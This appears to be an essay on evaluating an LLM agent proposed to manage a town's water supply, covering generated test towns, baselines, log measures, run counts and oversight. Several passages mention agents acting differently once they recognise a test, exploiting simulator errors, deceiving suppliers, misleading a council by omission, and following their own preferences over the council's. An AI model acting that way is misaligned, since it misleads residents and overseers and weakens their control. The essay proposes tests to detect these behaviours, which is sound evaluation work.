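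The full simulation would run in monthly steps and include droughts, unpaid bills, complaints and households that drill private wells when the price rises. But more detail isn't always better. Dörner and Funke describe three dimensions that the psychologist Wayne Gray used to compare simulations: tractability (how little training participants need), correspondence (how many aspects of a real task the simulation reproduces) and engagement (how seriously participants take it). Adding variables may improve correspondence, but human officials then need more practice before anyone can fairly compare them with an agent that reads the manual in seconds.

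### Generating many towns

An agent that does well in one simulated town may have found a plan that works only there, so the examiner should write a program that generates hundreds of towns. In one town, rain adds 80 units a year and repairs take three years. In another, lower water pressure reduces leakage but leaves the fire brigade short of water. The links between variables should differ as well as the numbers, because otherwise the agent could use the same plan everywhere with small adjustments.

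Some generated towns will be impossible to save. The examiner can remove them by checking that at least one policy keeps the taps running using only the information the agent has. This check was missing when experienced aid workers failed in Dagu. The examiner should also keep some towns where the existing policy is already good. Otherwise an agent that damages stable systems, as the advisers in Tanaland did, would never lose points for it.

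To detect recall, the examiner can present the same equations with meaningful names such as "groundwater" and with neutral names such as "variable K", much as Hesse did with human participants. A better result with meaningful names doesn't prove recall, because the agent may simply know that old pipes leak. Comparing new towns with a published simulation helps to separate the two, as these invented scores show:

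| | Meaningful names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Published simulation | 80 | 50 |
| Newly generated towns | 65 | 50 |

The names add 30 points in the published simulation, but only 15 in the new towns, where the gain must come from general knowledge because no model can have memorised them. The extra 15 points suggest that the agent remembers the published simulation, although general knowledge might also fit that simulation better. The examiner should also rescale the numbers in the neutral version, because otherwise the agent may recognise the simulation by its starting values.

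Runs have to be long enough for the slowest damage to appear. In the town above, the agent that orders no repairs has the healthiest budget until the water runs out after 17 years, so a ten-year test would miss the failure. The agent also shouldn't know when a run will end, since it could otherwise stop all repairs in the last two years without affecting its results. The examiner can also simulate another ten years after the agent's last month, with a fixed caretaker rule running the town. This can reveal problems the agent left behind that did not appear during its own run, such as the water running out in the sixth of those years.

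### What to compare the agent with

The examiner needs to compare the agent with at least four reference policies for the town. One leaves the existing settings alone, one acts at random, and one follows the simple repair rule. The fourth should be as strong as the examiner can make it without giving it information that the agent lacks. It could, for example, test each possible decision on a few hundred simulated futures. If the agent beats inaction but loses to the repair rule, its decisions helped the town, but less than a simple rule that a spreadsheet could apply.

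The town also needs to know how the agent compares with the people who would otherwise do the job. Experienced water managers should run a random selection of the same towns, with time to practise and the software they use at work. Managers differ, so the result of a comparison with only three of them would depend mostly on which three were chosen. Reither's small study of aid workers had the same weakness. Some managers should also run towns with the agent's advice, because a person and an AI system together did better than the AI alone in one of the inventory studies. If that happens here, the town has a good reason to keep the agent as an adviser.

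Examiners should report the results for water, money and residents' access to water separately, since any single score would depend on how they weight these goals.

### Turning human errors into log measures

Two agents can leave a town in the same condition for different reasons. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that outcome measures alone often don't show what went wrong. The errors psychologists recorded in people suggest what to look for in an agent's log.

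| Human error | Possible log measure | How the measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting delays | Weight on the supply line: the share of repairs under way that the agent subtracts before ordering more | It can be sensible to discount the promises of an unreliable contractor |
| Ignoring side effects | Share of the total damage that falls on variables the agent never inspected | The agent may have inferred the damage from another figure, or been unable to prevent it |
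| Acting without checking | Share of actions whose results the agent looked up once they were due | An agent can open a report and ignore it |
| Treating the present state as permanent | How much more accurate the agent's five-year forecasts are than a forecast of no change | A good forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision |
| Repair-service behaviour | Change in spending when the examiner swaps one complaint for another and leaves the town the same | A complaint may contain real information |
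| Jumping between topics | Share of measures the agent cancels before they can take effect | Cancelling a mistake early is good management |
| Reacting directly to the latest figures | Change in price or pumping after a purely random swing in a reading | The agent can't always know that a swing is random |
| Sticking to a wrong belief | How quickly an error that the examiner inserts grows or shrinks | Two runs also drift apart by chance |

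An examiner should not rely on these proposed measures until somebody has validated them. Researchers have estimated the weight LLM agents give the supply line in the Beer Game, but not in a task like this. The list is also incomplete. Dörner and Funke name seven areas in which people fail in complex situations, including selective information gathering, acting directly on current feedback and a lack of self-reflection. A log can record which figures an agent requested, but it can't show whether the agent reflected on its own methods. The agent's account of its reasoning may help, though it may not match what drives its decisions.

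The weight on the supply line needs to be measured with care, because different strategies can lead to the same order. In the second year of the simple repair rule, the town has 26 units of leakage to correct, including expected new leaks, and repairs worth 24 are under way. An agent that counts all of these repairs orders 2 more units, and one that ignores them orders 26. If the agent orders 14, it may be counting half of the repairs under way, or it may equally be ignoring them all and correcting only about half of the 26 units out of caution.

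The examiner can separate these explanations by saving the simulation at that point and changing one number at a time. In one copy, 6 more units of repairs are under way. In another, leakage is 6 units higher. The weight is then:

weight = fall in the order when 6 more units are under way / rise in the order when leakage is 6 units higher

An agent that counts half of the repairs under way lowers its order by 3 in the first copy and raises it by 6 in the second, so the weight is 0.5. A cautious agent that ignores these repairs doesn't change its order in the first copy, so the weight is 0. Since LLM agents can answer the same question differently, the examiner should repeat each version many times.

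The last measure in the table draws on a simple model that Cai and colleagues use to think about how mistakes spread:

e(t+1) = J·e(t) + ε

Here e is the size of an error, ε is any new error, and J is the factor by which old errors grow or shrink. Suppose a contractor in one copy of the town secretly skips repairs worth 4 units of leakage. If the agent notices and the gap between the two copies falls to 2 units in a year, J is about 0.5. If the agent keeps planning as though the repairs had happened and the gap reaches 6, J is about 1.5. Cai and colleagues offer the equation as an aid to analysis and have not measured J in real agents. An examiner who tries to measure it should also compare pairs of untouched copies to see how far they drift apart by chance.

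An examiner can validate the measures by building scripted agents with known faults. If the examiner programs an agent to count only 30 percent of the repairs under way, the measure should be near 0.3. The measure should also give similar results for the same agent in different towns, and predict which agents fail in towns that the examiner did not use to calculate it. The measure of hesitation and rashness in WinFire failed this kind of test. Developers shouldn't train agents on these measures, since an agent could learn to open every report without using the information in it.

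### How many runs and how many towns

In the Beer Game, GPT-5 mini's costs varied between identical runs by 45 percent of their average. Suppose the water agent varies as much. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, is:

standard error = variation between runs / √(number of runs)

The standard error of an agent's average cost is 45/√5, or about 20 percent, with 5 runs and 45/√30, or about 8 percent, with 30 runs. If the true average cost is 100, the average of 5 runs will fall between 80 and 120 about two times in three, and the average of 30 runs will fall between 92 and 108 equally often. Even with 30 runs for each of two agents, a difference of less than about 23 percent could easily be chance.

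All of this concerns a single town. Suppose the agent's true average also varies from town to town, by 30 percent. With m towns and n runs in each, the standard error for towns in general is:

standard error = √(30²/m + 45²/(m·n))

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs in one town | 30 | 31 percent |
| 300 runs in one town | 300 | 30 percent |
| One run in each of 30 towns | 30 | 10 percent |
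| Five runs in each of 60 towns | 300 | 5 percent |

The 270 extra runs in one town add almost nothing, because they only measure the agent's performance in that town more precisely. Thirty runs in 30 different towns are far more useful. But the examiner still needs repeated runs in some towns to tell whether an agent has trouble with a certain kind of town or is just inconsistent. Small inconsistencies matter more when several agents depend on each other, as with agent bullwhip in supply chains.

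Averages can also hide the results that matter most to residents. Suppose one agent rations water for 10 days in each of 30 runs, while another never rations it in 29 runs and does so for 300 days in the last. Both average 10 days. The examiner should therefore report the average of the worst tenth of runs beside the overall average. This is steadier than the single worst result, which tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. Somebody should also read the full logs of the worst tenth.

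Detecting rare disasters takes many more runs. If an agent empties the aquifer in one town out of 50, there is a 55 percent chance that a test of 30 towns will miss the problem. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, an examiner needs about 300 different towns with no failures. A reasonable plan would be one run in each of 300 towns to estimate averages and the rate of disasters, and another 15 runs in each of 20 towns to measure consistency.

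More runs can't correct an error that all of them share. Cai and colleagues make this point about sampling a model's answers repeatedly, which reduces random variation but not systematic error. Similarly, if the simulation gives every generated town too much rain, running 300 towns won't remove the resulting error.

### From the score to the role

Suppose the agent does well in all these tests. The argument that it could therefore manage the real town's water depends on four premises:

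1. The simulation contains the demands of the role.
2. The score reflects how well the agent steers.
3. The result holds for conditions that the test did not include.
4. The job in the real town resembles the job in the test.

Experienced managers can help check whether the simulation includes the role's demands. Dörner and Funke mention the critical incident technique as a way to construct complex scenarios. An examiner could ask water managers for the 40 most difficult incidents of their careers and count how many could occur in the simulation. A burst main probably could, but a contractor who lies about finished work or a stranger who emails the agent a forged order from the mayor might need extra programming. If 14 of the 40 can't occur, the score provides no evidence of how the agent would handle those 14.

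**Simulator error.** A simulation with all the right parts can still have the wrong numbers. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) cites a finding that demand forecasts were off by more than 20 percent for about 85 percent of rail projects and half of road projects. If rain adds 20 percent less groundwater than the simulation assumes, the repair rule that keeps the water level steady in the simulation empties the real aquifer in the 28th year.

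Checking the simulator against ten years of the town's records would catch some errors. However, cautious officials made the decisions in those years, and an agent may try prices or pumping rates that nobody has tried before. Comparison with the records won't reveal the simulator's errors in those cases. An agent that searches for high scores may even exploit these errors, as it could exploit the unlimited profit from vans in the Tailorshop.

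The examiner should therefore include towns whose manual is wrong. If the manual lists 100 units of rain but the town receives 80, a good agent should notice the falling water level and change its plan, or at least tell the council that the level doesn't match the manual. Doing so would be some evidence that the agent can cope with errors in the examiner's own simulator, though only the kinds the examiner thought of.

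**Recognition of being tested.** An agent may behave differently if it thinks the town isn't real, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done when it took customers' complaints for test questions. The score may then not reflect how well the agent steers. A high score is still good evidence of ability, because an agent can't keep 300 varied aquifers full without being able to manage them. A low score is harder to interpret, because suspicion may have caused it. Recognition weakens evidence about conduct most, since an agent that reports honestly while it believes an examiner is reading may not do so in office.

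To test whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, evaluators can assign the cues at random. In half of the runs, they could tell the agent that the town is simulated, and in the other half they could present the same town through ordinary office emails and invoices. This is better than comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because strange events can make an agent suspicious and also make a town hard to manage. Suspicion would then go with poor results even if it did no harm. If the agent takes more risks with one version, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the situation. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

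The town could also run the agent alongside its staff for a year, giving it real data but not carrying out its recommendations. This would remove most of the artificial cues. But the town couldn't observe the effects of recommendations it didn't carry out, and a year is too short to show what happens to an aquifer that takes 17 years to run dry.

**Model updates.** The examiner tests a particular model with particular instructions, tools and memory. If the supplier replaces the model, the old score is only a rough guide to the new agent. Smaller changes matter too. Rewording the objective raised one model's costs in the Beer Game by 70 percent. Even without an update, the job can stop resembling the test, because an agent that has been in office for six years has a long record of its own decisions, while each test run began with none.

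The town should stay on one version of the agent and repeat part of the evaluation before accepting a new one. If the standard deviation of costs between runs is 45 percent of the mean, an examiner needs about 80 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent rise in costs. These runs should use newly generated towns, because the old ones may have entered the new model's training data.

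**Contested goals.** A price rise pays for repairs and discourages waste, but it takes a larger share of a poor household's income. Residents can disagree about it even if they accept the same forecast. Yan and colleagues studied such a conflict in public transport. LLM agents representing communities in Chicago and Houston voted on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and fees for drivers. A conventional planning model ranked the same 27 policies, either by total benefit to travellers or by benefit to the worst-off traveller. The agents, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, consistently favoured lower taxes than those in the policies the planning model ranked highest.

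These are old models, and the aversion may accurately reflect how residents would vote. But a similar aversion in a water manager could leave the repair budget short year after year. An examiner can look for it by giving the agent the same town under different councils: one that forbids price rises, one that puts the groundwater first, and one that protects the poorest households. The agent's decisions should change with the council's instructions. If the price stays low whatever the council wants, the agent is following a preference of its own, or one acquired in training.

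An agent that passes this test can competently pursue several different goals. The test can't show which council is right, however many runs it includes.

### Values and authority

An agent can keep an aquifer full without being honest or fair. An agent that forecasts a shortage accurately can also identify which figures to leave out of its report to mislead the council. Some models in the vending machine simulation earned good profits while deceiving their suppliers.

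The examiner can add situations in which bad conduct would improve the score. For example, the agent might have a chance to meet its budget by cutting off a district that rarely complains, split a large contract to keep each part below the spending cap, or delay bad news until after an election. The examiner can then check the log to see what it did. An agent that takes these opportunities shouldn't get the job, however well it manages the water. Refusing them is some evidence of good conduct, but the agent may have recognized the test, and nobody can list every such opportunity that will arise in the real job.

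Competence doesn't give anyone a right to govern. A retired engineer who would run the water supply better than the council would still need a legal appointment, and residents would need some way to object to decisions and remove whoever is responsible. In Albania, the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way that no algorithm can be. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes the researcher Ganascia, who worries that a machine offering the "right" answer prevents any deliberation.

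Ganascia's objection is strong against giving an agent final authority. It is weaker against the water agent, because the council still debates the goals and can overrule the agent's decisions. Competence matters to legitimacy here too, since a council would be neglecting its duty if it handed its pumps to an agent that had failed the test. But the objection is strong again if the council's control is only nominal. If the agent makes 200 decisions a month and an official needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes almost 17 hours, so an official with two hours to spare will approve most of them unread.

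An examiner can test this supervision along with the agent. In a simulated town, the examiner could mix 20 harmful decisions in with several hundred sound ones, then record how many the officials stop and how long they take. If they stop only five, the agent has more authority in practice than the council meant to give it.
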